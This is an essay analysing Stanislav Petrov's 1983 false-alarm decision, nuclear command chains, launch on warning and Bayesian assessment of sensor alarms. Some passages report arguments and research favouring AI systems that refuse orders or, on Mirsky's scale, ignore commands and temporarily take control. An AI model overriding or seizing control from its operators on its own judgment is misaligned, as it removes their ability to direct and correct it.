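# Doubting the sensor or refusing the order: what Stanislav Petrov's decision shows about withholding military force

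## Where force can be withheld between a warning and an attack

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The centre's computer indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false and told his superiors so.

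Writers often cite Petrov as a man who refused to fire. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the world escaped some of its worst catastrophes because "the boots on the ground refused to follow orders", and he names Petrov as maybe the best example. He uses the case to support giving AI systems a robust moral sense of their own, since they may one day fill the ranks of armies.

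Yet nobody had ordered Petrov to fire. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, places him several command posts below anyone who could have started a launch. His job was to assess the warning, and he controlled no missiles. Patel also writes that Petrov "refused to alert his higher-ups", but in Podvig's account the alarm went up the chain automatically and Petrov sent his own assessment after it. He may have refused nothing and simply not believed the computer. If so, an argument for machines that refuse orders may not be able to use him as an example at all. The answer depends on how a warning leads to an attack and who can stop it at each point.

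### From the sensor to the weapon

Nuclear forces show the chain most clearly, because a different person is responsible for almost every link. It starts with sensors: a satellite detects the infrared light of a missile's exhaust, and a radar picks up the warhead later, once it has climbed above the horizon. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), radar alone might have given the Soviet leadership 15 minutes of warning in 1983, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Software then determines whether a flash of light counts as a launch. The Soviet software also graded the alarm, from a single target up to a massive launch.

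The alarm reaches the duty officer, who assesses it and reports up the chain of command. The officer has the computer's assessment and may have some way to check it, such as the raw satellite picture or a second sensor. The officer decides only whether to call the alarm real, false or uncertain. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, estimates eight to 15 minutes for the checks. Doubting an alarm is part of the officer's job. Forden and colleagues describe Petrov's centre as "charged with validating any warnings" that the satellites produced.

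The assessment then goes to higher command posts, where officers can compare it with reports from other sensors and add their own judgement. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig's website, lists at least three such layers above the satellite centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Because serious alarms also went up automatically, the duty officer could not withhold them from his superiors and could only advise on alarms they already had or would soon receive.

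At the top of the chain of command, leaders receive a summary of the threat and a set of options. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers, hears their assessment, and then decides alone; neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly lacked that sole power. Several Soviet leaders had to agree during a conference call, and they could first send only a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles.

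Once leaders order an attack, the people below them check instead whether the order is authentic. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the American procedure. The Pentagon's war room asks the president for a special code. If the code is right, the war room sends the launch crews a message shorter than a tweet, containing the war plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons and another code that must match one in the crew's safe. If the codes match, the crew assumes that the order came from the president. An underground missile crew can finish its checklist in little more than a minute, and after that nobody can call the missile back.

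A launch order contains no evidence of an attack, so the crew that receives it can confirm that the order is valid but not that the warning behind it was reliable. The duty officer sees the evidence on a screen but has neither an order nor a weapon. The president has both an assessment and the power to act on it, but disobeys nobody by deciding not to launch. Only people in the war room and the launch crews, who act after the president's decision, can refuse an order. Petrov worked at the warning stage, before that decision.

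On an ordinary battlefield, the whole chain from warning to attack can consist of one soldier who sees the target, hears the order and holds the weapon. The reasons for not firing are easiest to confuse in that case.

### Four questions that can stop the chain

Whoever stands in the chain, a "no" to any of these questions is a reason to stop:

1. Is the report true?
2. Is the order authentic?
3. Is the order lawful, and within the authority of the person who gave it?
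4. Is it right to carry out?

Epistemic restraint means withholding force because one doubts that the reported facts are true. Normative refusal means declining an order because carrying it out would be unlawful or wrong, even though one accepts that the order is genuine and factually well founded.

Doubt about authenticity fits neither description. An authentic order comes from the person entitled to give it and is confirmed by the agreed codes or procedure. Someone can doubt that an order is authentic without doubting that an attack is under way. A president misled by a faulty satellite could send an authentic order, and a forged order could arrive during a real attack. Evidence about whether an attack is likely can still affect whether an order seems authentic. Blair notes that American submarines would surface to confirm a launch order if it came without any earlier rise in alert, presumably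 because such an order would look odd.

Normative refusal also needs to distinguish between orders that are unlawful and orders that are wrong. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has said that military law binds its members "to follow orders provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". His statement covers authenticity and legality but does not address an order that is lawful and terrible. Blair complains of this gap. When Kehler and the general then in charge of the command assured the public that the military would disobey an illegal nuclear order, Blair took their comments to mean that it could not refuse one that was merely a horrifying mistake.

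All these reasons can look the same from outside, because in each case nothing happens. The counterfactual test for distinguishing them is to ask whether the person would still have held back if they had believed the warning and known the order was genuine.

Suppose headquarters tells two officers that a bus is carrying captured enemy soldiers and orders each of them to destroy it. Neither fires. The first looks through his sight and thinks it is a school bus. The second believes the report but refuses to kill prisoners. If both then saw a clear photograph of the captured soldiers in their seats, the first would fire, since he held back only because he thought children were on board. The second would still refuse, because his refusal is normative. The first officer's restraint is epistemic, so it would not protect the prisoners once he knew they were on the bus.

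Real cases are harder than this invented one in at least two ways. First, legal language can hide a factual doubt. A third officer might have orders that describe the passengers as armed fighters on their way to the front. He suspects that they are prisoners and says that shooting them would be a crime. He sounds like the second officer, but if he would have fired on armed fighters, he is disputing the report, and his restraint is epistemic. Second, people can have both reasons at once, or may look harder for a flaw in the evidence because they dread what follows if it is sound. The test concerns something that did not happen, so the answer has to come from indirect signs: what the person checked, what they said at the time, and what new information would have changed their mind.

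### Launch on warning

In nuclear forces, the time available for these questions depends on policy. Launch on warning is a policy of firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way during the Cold War. Podvig uses that phrase for launching later, when some warheads have already exploded and others are still on their way.

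The policy is meant to deter attack. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, and a country that can fire them before they are hit gives an attacker less reason to try. Harold Brown, a future US defense secretary, found the idea useful for this reason in 1970. Others inside the government thought it relied too much on the sensors. In 1979 William Odom, then on the White House security staff, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and an earlier planning study had noted that ballistic missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled.

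A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the conference, the codes and the launch must all happen in that time. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Blair puts it at six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing that may last 30 seconds. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. On any of these estimates, the president would have no time to look for new evidence before deciding.

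Under launch on warning, leaders must judge whether an attack is real from sensor data and the operators' interpretation of it. A country that waits for the first strike to land gets confirmation from the explosions, but only after terrible losses. Podvig argues that in 1983 Soviet leaders would have waited, even after a preliminary command, until they had confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. The National Security Archive cites Blair for the contrary view that launch on warning became central to Soviet posture as the warning systems improved, but acknowledges that Soviet strategy is largely undocumented. Podvig explains the procedure step by step, and his account seems the better guide to 1983, but it too rests mostly on memoirs and interviews. Russian doctrine has since changed, at least on paper. In the 2020 text, Russia reserves a right to use nuclear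 weapons if it receives reliable data of a missile launch against itself or its allies.

Short deadlines also limit how far a crew can question an order. A crew with a minute to work through a checklist has no time to debate whether the order is legal, so legal review has to happen earlier. Blair reports that military lawyers have already vetted the American target plans. The crew is unlikely to catch anything the lawyers missed.

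How long each side can wait before firing also depends on the other side's plans. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch give Russia and China a reason to fire sooner if they believe an attack has begun. The Pentagon official in charge of the current strategy review reportedly wants to give such plans less emphasis. If that happens and Moscow and Beijing believe it, their officers might have a little more time to doubt a warning.

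### Two abilities and two grants of authority

So far, AI has been entering the nuclear chain at the point where someone decides whether to believe an alarm. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software under development for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. She also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to detect malfunctioning sensors. She cautions that detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat, which requires an understanding of politics that such systems may lack.

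Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with humans, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in 2024. An AI that only assesses warnings is in roughly Petrov's position. It can misjudge an alarm or usefully question it, but it has no launch order to refuse.

To judge whether an alarm is real, a machine has to weigh conflicting sensors and account for how often alarms are false. It needs only enough authority to report that an alarm is probably false and have someone consider the report. To refuse an order, it has to work out what the order would do, to whom, and which laws or moral limits that would violate. It also needs much more authority, because letting a machine leave a valid order undone takes some power away from the person who gave it. A machine can have either ability without the other. One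 that classifies targets very well might destroy a bus even after correctly identifying the passengers as prisoners, and one with an unbreakable rule against killing prisoners might destroy the same bus because a false report called them fighters.

Disobedience alone does not show which capacity produced it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts with a guide dog that refuses its blind handler's command to step into the road when a car is coming. The dog disobeys because the handler has missed a fact, and a handler who knew about the car would not give the order. Mirsky grades such behaviour in machines by how much independence they have been given. The scale runs from offering corrections that a person may reject, through ignoring an unsafe command, to temporarily taking control, and holding fire ranks fairly low on it.

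Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, come closer to the distinction between doubt and refusal. They separate objective grounds for not complying, where evidence shows that the machine must not or cannot comply, from normative ones, where the command conflicts with law or ethics. A person may override a legal or ethical objection if they understand the violation and accept liability for it, but may not override an objection based on danger to bystanders. This rule is workable for their examples, taxis and household robots, but it gives conflicting answers about the bus. A commander could override the objection that killing prisoners is illegal, but not the objection that it is deadly to other people.

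## What Petrov did on 26 September 1983 and why

Petrov did not normally command the shift at Serpukhov-15, the secret site south of Moscow where the Soviet Union received data from its early-warning satellites. *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), a long interview for a Danish newspaper, describes him as deputy head of an analysis department who was standing in for a friend. He had written instructions for the technical staff, and Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, so he probably knew better than most officers how it could fail.

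The Soviet Union had been developing the satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), since the early 1970s, but according to Podvig the military formally accepted it only in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. The satellites took turns watching the American missile fields. Podvig counts seven working satellites that September, while Forden and colleagues count nine. Chatham House notes that 12 had already failed by then.

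Almost everything known about the night itself comes from Petrov. He kept silent for ten years, until his former superior, Colonel General Yury Votintsev, made the incident public in his memoirs. The interviews quoted here took place 15 to 33 years after the event and conflict on many details.

### Five launches in a few minutes

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red panel lit up with one word. English versions translate it as "launch" or "start", presumably because the Russian *pusk* can mean either, and "start" has caused some confusion. Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, describes Petrov poised over a red START button that would have begun a retaliatory strike, when it was only a warning light.

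The first alarm showed a single missile. In the BBC's thirtieth-anniversary article, *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalls that the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The computer changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike" and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov was watching from a glass-walled room above the main hall. His crew, which numbered from 100 to 240 people depending on the interview, jumped up to look at him, and he shouted through the intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

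The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. Chatham House says that readings from other satellites matched the first, though this is hard to reconcile with the later explanation that the alarm came from a reflection visible from one angle. The operators watching the satellite picture, however, saw no missile. Petrov told Libak that a real launch appeared on the monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped trail, and that he had seen many of them during American tests. Podvig also treats the alarm as having failed the visual check. Chatham House instead blames bad weather for the lack of visual confirmation. If that is right, Petrov had weaker grounds for doubting the alarm, because an empty screen is evidence against a launch only if a launch would have shown up on it.

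He also had a direct line to the warning system's headquarters. He told Libak that he picked it up and stammered "This is insane", and that his superior replied that he could see the alarm too and told Petrov to take it easy and do his job. Soon afterwards Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Votintsev told Lebedev that this happened "literally within a minute", while other accounts give three to five minutes.

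Many accounts add that ground radars detected no missiles. *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, an Associated Press (AP) article published by The Times of Israel and based on a 2015 interview with Petrov, lists the lack of radar confirmation among his reasons. The timing makes this doubtful. Lebedev says the satellites could detect missiles 15 minutes before the radars. If Petrov reported within five minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of radar detections became informative only later, while he waited to find out whether he had been right. He may have confused the two periods in memory. The journalists may also have confused the radar crews with the people watching the satellite picture, since the BBC mentions "satellite radar operators" who told him they had registered no missiles.

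Petrov told the BBC that he waited 23 minutes before he was sure that nothing was coming. Senior officers, including Votintsev, arrived at the command post within about an hour.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the position of Cosmos 1382, the satellite monitoring the missile fields at the time, and found that it was in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun when the alarm sounded. The Soviet designers had chosen to view the missile fields at a grazing angle so that reflected sunlight would have to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared. But high clouds sit above much of that air. Close to the equinox, when the sun, clouds and satellite were in line, the clouds could reflect a flash to the sensor as bright as a missile's exhaust. The computer counted more launches as different clouds caught the light.

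Forden and colleagues call the clouds a guess, but other evidence fits that guess. According to Podvig, the official investigation reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit as a backup, which let it always see the American missile fields from two angles, at least one of them free of reflections.

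Petrov told Libak that before the alarm he had noticed on his monitor that the line between day and night was crossing the United States just as the satellite came into position, and he thought this might upset its calculations. If he remembered correctly, he had a good idea of the actual fault before he called headquarters. But he said this in 2004, after reading or hearing about several years of technical investigation, and hindsight could easily have made his memory more definite.

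### What he reported and what he disobeyed

The BBC article says that Petrov breached his instructions by deciding not to report the launches to his superiors, but it also says that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a system malfunction. According to the AP interview, he told his commander that the system was giving false information. GBH (2017), a public radio station in Boston, says that he recorded a malfunction instead of warning the chain of command of an attack.

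These versions conflict less than they seem to, because Petrov reported a false alarm rather than an attack. Votintsev independently recalled that Petrov had told the command posts the launch data was false. The claim that Petrov kept quiet probably arose because people repeated that he did not report an attack and left out the phone call.

Petrov also could not have kept the alarm secret if, as Podvig believes, it went up the chain of command automatically. Forden and colleagues, more cautiously, call automatic transmission possible because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. In Libak's version of the phone call, Petrov's superior can already see the alarm, which supports the view that it went automatically at least as far as the superior.

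Sources disagree about whether Petrov broke a rule. He told the BBC that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readings, and that the people watching the satellite picture were only a support service. According to a December 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, the protocol also called for him to confirm an attack at once, and he had written it himself. On this account he set aside his own procedure. But Lebedev describes a directive, also written by Petrov, that let him either confirm the alarm or declare it false. Lebedev's version fits the centre's task better, because an officer who had to agree with the computer every time could not validate its warnings.

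Without the text of the instructions, the strongest supportable criticism of Petrov is that he gave the computer less weight than the rules prescribed. That took some nerve in a military proud of its automated system, but he departed from procedure only in how he judged the facts. The only order recorded in these interviews is his superior's instruction to do his job, which Petrov obeyed.

The reprimand does not suggest that Petrov refused an order either. The investigating commission, which reported to the defence minister, reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly. According to the Sun Journal, he had spent the alarm with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and did not write things down as they happened. The BBC says explicitly that he was reprimanded for the logbook and not for his decision.

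Petrov thought that the commission was looking for scapegoats. He said that officers praised him at first and one promised to recommend him for a medal, but that a medal would have drawn attention to faults in a system that powerful people had built. Votintsev insisted that Petrov had acted correctly and that his superiors had noted it. The choice of charge is only weak evidence of what the commission thought of Petrov's judgement, because accusing him of wrongly doubting the computer would have meant discussing why the computer was wrong. Petrov told the Sun Journal that nobody had persecuted him and that he had gone on commanding shifts in the bunker. He left the service about a year later.

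### Whether a launch could have followed

Petrov's fame rests on the idea that Soviet leaders would have fired if he had confirmed the attack. In some versions, the decision to fire is even his. Hunt, reviewing *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the arms race, writes that Petrov had ten minutes to determine whether to launch a counterattack. In the *TIME* article *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, Shuster (2017) describes Petrov's role more accurately, but still presents a scenario in which the leadership launches while the American missiles are in the air.

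Podvig thinks this outcome was extremely unlikely. He traces Soviet policy to the late 1960s, when rival missile designers were promoting different strategies and the government set up a commission to decide between them. The commission considered launch on warning but chose instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still retaliate. Launch on warning was also impractical because the Soviet Union had no radars close enough to the United States to confirm an attack early.

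The preliminary command and the wait for explosions on Soviet soil followed from that choice. By 1983 the military was preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but Podvig says the wait would have remained. He adds that the leaders might not have retaliated even after a single explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident.

Earlier false alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East, while showing the system to a visiting Communist Party official, ran a training program on the combat computer without telling his superiors. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system registered test data about an American missile as a real one. Neither alarm set off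 the launch procedure. Podvig also found that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so the officers there had experience of disbelieving them.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reached a similar conclusion, telling AP that the leadership would have waited for the radars before retaliating. In 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither Russia nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single system. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, quoted the statement. A government has obvious reasons to say this, so the statement would be weak evidence on its own.

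The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a more dangerous Soviet system, built on launch on warning, in which the General Staff could start a missile attack without political permission. Blair, the American specialist on nuclear command, told the South China Morning Post (*No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*) that the September 1983 incident was the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war.

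Podvig's earlier work is also less reassuring. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book he edited, calls a launch-on-warning strike the main option in Soviet doctrine. In *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk*, from 2006, he wrote that both superpowers apparently thought the option was worth its dangers. His account has changed, and other historians may not accept the newer one.

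Yet the 2001 chapter also says that the system would not release a launch order until it had produced a "missile attack" signal, which required radar to confirm what the satellites had detected. So even if the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning, the radars should have stopped the process, because there were no missiles in flight for them to detect.

Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, worried that Yuri Andropov's government, which feared a surprise American attack, might have decided to strike first. According to the 2001 chapter, a Soviet first strike would have required the supreme commander and the defence minister together to order a "missile attack" signal by hand. This arrangement was meant to prevent one person from starting a war alone, but the two men could still have ordered a strike if fear had led them both to agree to it. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces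 had killed 269 people by shooting down a Korean airliner that they had mistaken for an American spy plane. That decision went through a much shorter chain of command, but it shows that procedures did not always catch a mistake.

There is a strong case that the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles on satellite data alone, but it is less certain what else would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The General Staff might have called the leaders together, and the leaders might have sent the preliminary command, which would have brought Soviet forces a step closer to firing during one of the worst years of the Cold War. Petrov probably removed that smaller risk, although officers above him would probably have recognised the alarm as false in any case.

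Podvig still admires Petrov, and says in an interview for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that it took "courage and guts" to tell a rigid hierarchy that its prized computer was wrong. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would use his report, and he had to give it as if it mattered.

### Petrov's own explanations

Petrov's actions are clearer than his reasons, because his explanations changed from one interview to the next. In an early account, which Hoffman reported in the *Washington Post* in 1999, Petrov described a funny feeling in his gut and said, "I didn't want to make a mistake" (also quoted by RFE/RL). He could have meant either reporting a false alarm as an attack or missing a real one. He explained himself more fully in later interviews.

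| Interview | Reasons to doubt the alarm | Remarks on responsibility for a war |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004, Libak | No missile trail on the monitors; too few missiles; the Americans were not suicidal | None |
| May 2004, Lebedev | Five missiles could not have destroyed the country | Before every shift he resolved not to unleash a world war, but that night he had no time to think |
| 2004, South China Morning Post | Intuition; a real attack would not come as five missiles from one place | None; he was "just doing my job" |
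| December 2004, Sun Journal | Too few missiles; such an attack would be crazy | None; his "feeling of duty took over" |
| 2013, BBC | The alert had passed its checks suspiciously well; operators had registered no missiles | None; he knew that nobody could correct his mistake |
| 2015, AP in The Times of Israel | No radar confirmation; he had to judge the computer | He had no time to think about starting a world war |
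| 2015, Shuster | None beyond odds of 50-50 | He did not want to be responsible for a third world war |
| 2016, GBH | Gut feeling; the Americans probably did not want war | He would not be the cause of a world war, even if he went to prison |

Petrov mentioned one factual reason, the small number of missiles, in all four interviews from 2004, and Forden and colleagues had already reported it in 2000. He was less consistent about how he weighed his reasons. He told the South China Morning Post that he would have reported a real strike if he had relied on his brain alone, and that his intuition led him not to, yet at the same time he gave a logical argument about five missiles. He may have used "intuition" for a judgement that he reached before he could set out his reasons.

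The remarks about responsibility are harder to interpret. The simplest explanation would be that Petrov embellished the story as he became famous. The 2014 docudrama *The Man Who Saved the World* has him speak of not wanting to set off a nuclear war, and the strongest version, from GBH, dates from 2016. But when AP asked him about this part of the film in 2015, he apologised and said that he had not had time to think about whether he would start a world war, and that he "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was".

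Petrov had told Lebedev something similar ten years before the film, at the time of an award from a peace organisation, so the film did not invent the idea. He described a resolution that he renewed whenever he came on duty. When Lebedev asked whether he had considered it during the alarm, Petrov said he had only had time to "work, work, work". This may be his most useful statement, because it accounts for both kinds of answer. He began every shift with a general dread of starting a war, and when the siren sounded he concentrated on the data.

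Petrov does not make this distinction in the *TIME* and GBH interviews. When Shuster reached him by telephone in the summer of 2015, Petrov, apparently in a bad mood, mentioned both the odds and his dread of responsibility. That same year he flatly denied to AP that he had thought about it. He was answering a specific question about the film, so his answer to AP probably deserves more weight than a brief remark by telephone. The GBH interview is the latest, more than three decades after the event, and he had by then told the story to a constant stream of visitors. It is still evidence of how he understood himself at the end of his life.

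Even the GBH version does not amount to a refusal to retaliate. If the United States had really launched, the Americans would already have started a third world war, so Petrov could have caused one only by confirming an attack that was not happening. His next thought in that interview, that the people across the ocean "probably don't want war", is also a reason to think that the missiles were not real. His fear of causing a war made a false confirmation seem worse to him and may have led him to want more evidence before confirming an attack.

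His uncertainty fits this reading. He gave the odds as 50-50 to the BBC, AP and *TIME*, and told the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. An officer who calls an alarm false at even odds is choosing which of two errors to risk, as well as reporting a belief. But Petrov's choice still depended on doubt, and nothing in the interviews suggests he would have called the alarm false if he had been certain it was real.

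### The order that never came

Half of the counterfactual test concerns what Petrov would have done if given a genuine order. The record cannot show this, because he never received one.

There is some evidence of what Petrov would have done if he had believed the warning. If the computer had shown hundreds of missiles from many bases and the operators had seen their trails on the monitors, nearly all the reasons he gave for doubt would have disappeared, and he would probably have confirmed the attack. He told the South China Morning Post that he would have had to report the strike as real if he had gone by reason alone, which implies that he accepted the duty to report an attack he believed in. He had also written instructions for the centre, and he told GBH that the idea of a pacifist soldier was absurd.

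However, Petrov also described his resolution to Lebedev and told GBH that he was willing to go to prison. A man who felt like that might have hesitated even with clear evidence of an attack. Petrov said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. He told the BBC that another officer would have raised the alarm, although nine years earlier he had told Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently. If he was right about his colleagues, his independence from military habit mattered a great deal. But he used it to contradict a computer, and it is not safe to infer that he would also have contradicted a commander.

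The evidence supports epistemic restraint. Petrov disputed the warning and reported it as false, which is about as well established as anything in the story. Votintsev confirms it, and even the BBC article that accuses Petrov of not reporting describes the phone call. Doubt was probably his main reason, but this is less certain because it depends on his memory and he sometimes gave equal weight to his dread of causing a war. There is no evidence of normative refusal from that night. Petrov might have refused or obeyed a genuine launch order, and his decision about the satellites gives little reason to expect one over the other.

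## How an officer or a machine judges a warning false

Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and reported a false alarm. An officer can use evidence to estimate the odds, but what he should report also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The decision therefore depends partly on his values, even though it at first looks purely factual.

### Weighing an alarm

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, the rule is:

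odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there is none. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability of an attack, however frightening it looks.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before an alarm shows five missiles. If there is an attack, the probability of such an alarm is 0.1, because most attacks would look far bigger. If there is no attack, the probability is 0.0001, because the satellites seldom make this mistake. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.0001, or 1,000. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% probability of an attack.

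The figure is this low, even though the system raises this alarm wrongly on only one quiet night in 10,000, because quiet nights are so much more common than nights of attack. Over ten million quiet nights and ten thousand nights of attack, which keeps the odds at 1 to 1,000, the alarm would sound on about a thousand nights of each kind. An officer who had only the alarm to go on could not tell which kind of night it was.

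Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles is already reflected in the figure of 0.1. Suppose instead that the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, that 90% of real attacks looked like that, and that false alarms of that size were just as rare. The same calculation would then give a 90% chance that the attack was real.

Suppose next that enough time has passed for any missiles to rise above the horizon, and the radars detect nothing. The probability of this is 0.05 if there is an attack and 0.99 if there is none. The likelihood ratio is about 0.05, which lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 5%. If the radars had detected missiles, the ratio would have been 0.95 divided by 0.01, and the probability would have risen to about 99%. But the absence of a radar detection is evidence only once missiles would be above the horizon, so it probably came too late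 to help Petrov.

All these results depend heavily on the starting odds. In the table, only those odds change, while the alarm and the radars stay the same.

| Odds of an attack before the alarm | Probability after the alarm | Probability after radar silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99% | 83% |
| 1 to 100 | 91% | 34% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% |

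Two officers could agree about the satellites and the radars and still disagree about whether a war had started, if they began with different estimates of how likely an attack was. Putting the odds at 1 to 1,000 every night would mean expecting a war within about three years. Some Soviet leaders may have been that fearful in 1983, but the odds should be much lower in a calmer year.

Nobody can look up the right figure, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated a similar figure, the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because of a false alarm. Their median was 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Spreading those yearly figures evenly over the nights of a year and putting them into the example gives a probability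 between about 0.05% and 16% after the five-missile alarm. That range still leaves out deliberate attacks.

The false-alarm rate may also be uncertain. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) separates uncertainty about how often a detector gives false alarms from the randomness of when the next one comes. Research can reduce only the first. Petrov's satellites had been in service for nine months, too short to learn how often they made rare mistakes. If a false five-missile alarm were ten times as common as the example assumes, the probability of an attack after the alarm would drop from 50% to 9%.

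A low starting figure is also risky. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that an enemy could take advantage of watch officers who think a surprise attack unlikely and look for harmless explanations. If an enemy knew that officers dismissed five-missile alarms, it would have a reason to begin with five missiles, and the figure of 0.1 would then be too low.

### A second kind of sensor

An officer can multiply likelihood ratios in this way only if the satellites' and radars' errors are independent. Suppose a second satellite of the same type also reports five missiles. Its alarm is strong evidence of an attack if only an unrelated fault could have caused it falsely. But if sunlight on the same clouds could trigger both satellites, a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other likely, and an officer who treated the second alarm as independent evidence would overestimate the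 chance of an attack.

American designers dealt with this by pairing satellites with radars, which rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud can look like the heat of a missile's motor to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo. US senators Hart and Goldwater call this combination dual phenomenology in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) and consider it an important check on ambiguous data.

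In the thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) worked out what it would take for satellites and radars to be mistaken together. Their false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes and roughly agree on where the missiles came from and where they were going. If each kind of sensor gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times, the two alarms would overlap, even briefly, only about once in 26,000 years.

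Relying on one kind of sensor is much riskier. Marsh counted about one serious false alarm a year and concluded that an accidental nuclear war might happen after an average of one year if the president were willing to retaliate on such a warning alone. She treated this as the shortest plausible time, since a false alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

But waiting for the radars takes time. Marsh estimated they would confirm a launch between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after it happened. For a missile fired from the Soviet Union, that left the president 17 to 21 minutes to decide, far longer than Blair and Lewis later estimated. For a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, it left two and a half minutes at best and no time at worst.

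The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of sensor share no equipment that could fail. In practice, computers combine their data and communication lines transmit the result, and a fault in either can produce a warning even when no sensor has.

### The false alarms of June 1980

Such a fault produced warnings of a Soviet attack three times between 28 May and 6 June 1980. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, collected the data from all American warning sensors and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles.

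Hart and Goldwater traced the alarms to a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Podvig, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), puts the chip's price at 47 cents and notes that the stray 2s do not explain every number that appeared.

On 28 May the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the one in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began a technical investigation. A second incident, early on 3 June, lasted much longer. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Several minutes later the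 Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly all landed already.

The officers had a good way to check. Data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles also reached the command posts directly, without passing through the faulty equipment. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers decided within minutes that the warning was wrong, for three reasons:

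- The sensors had detected no missiles.
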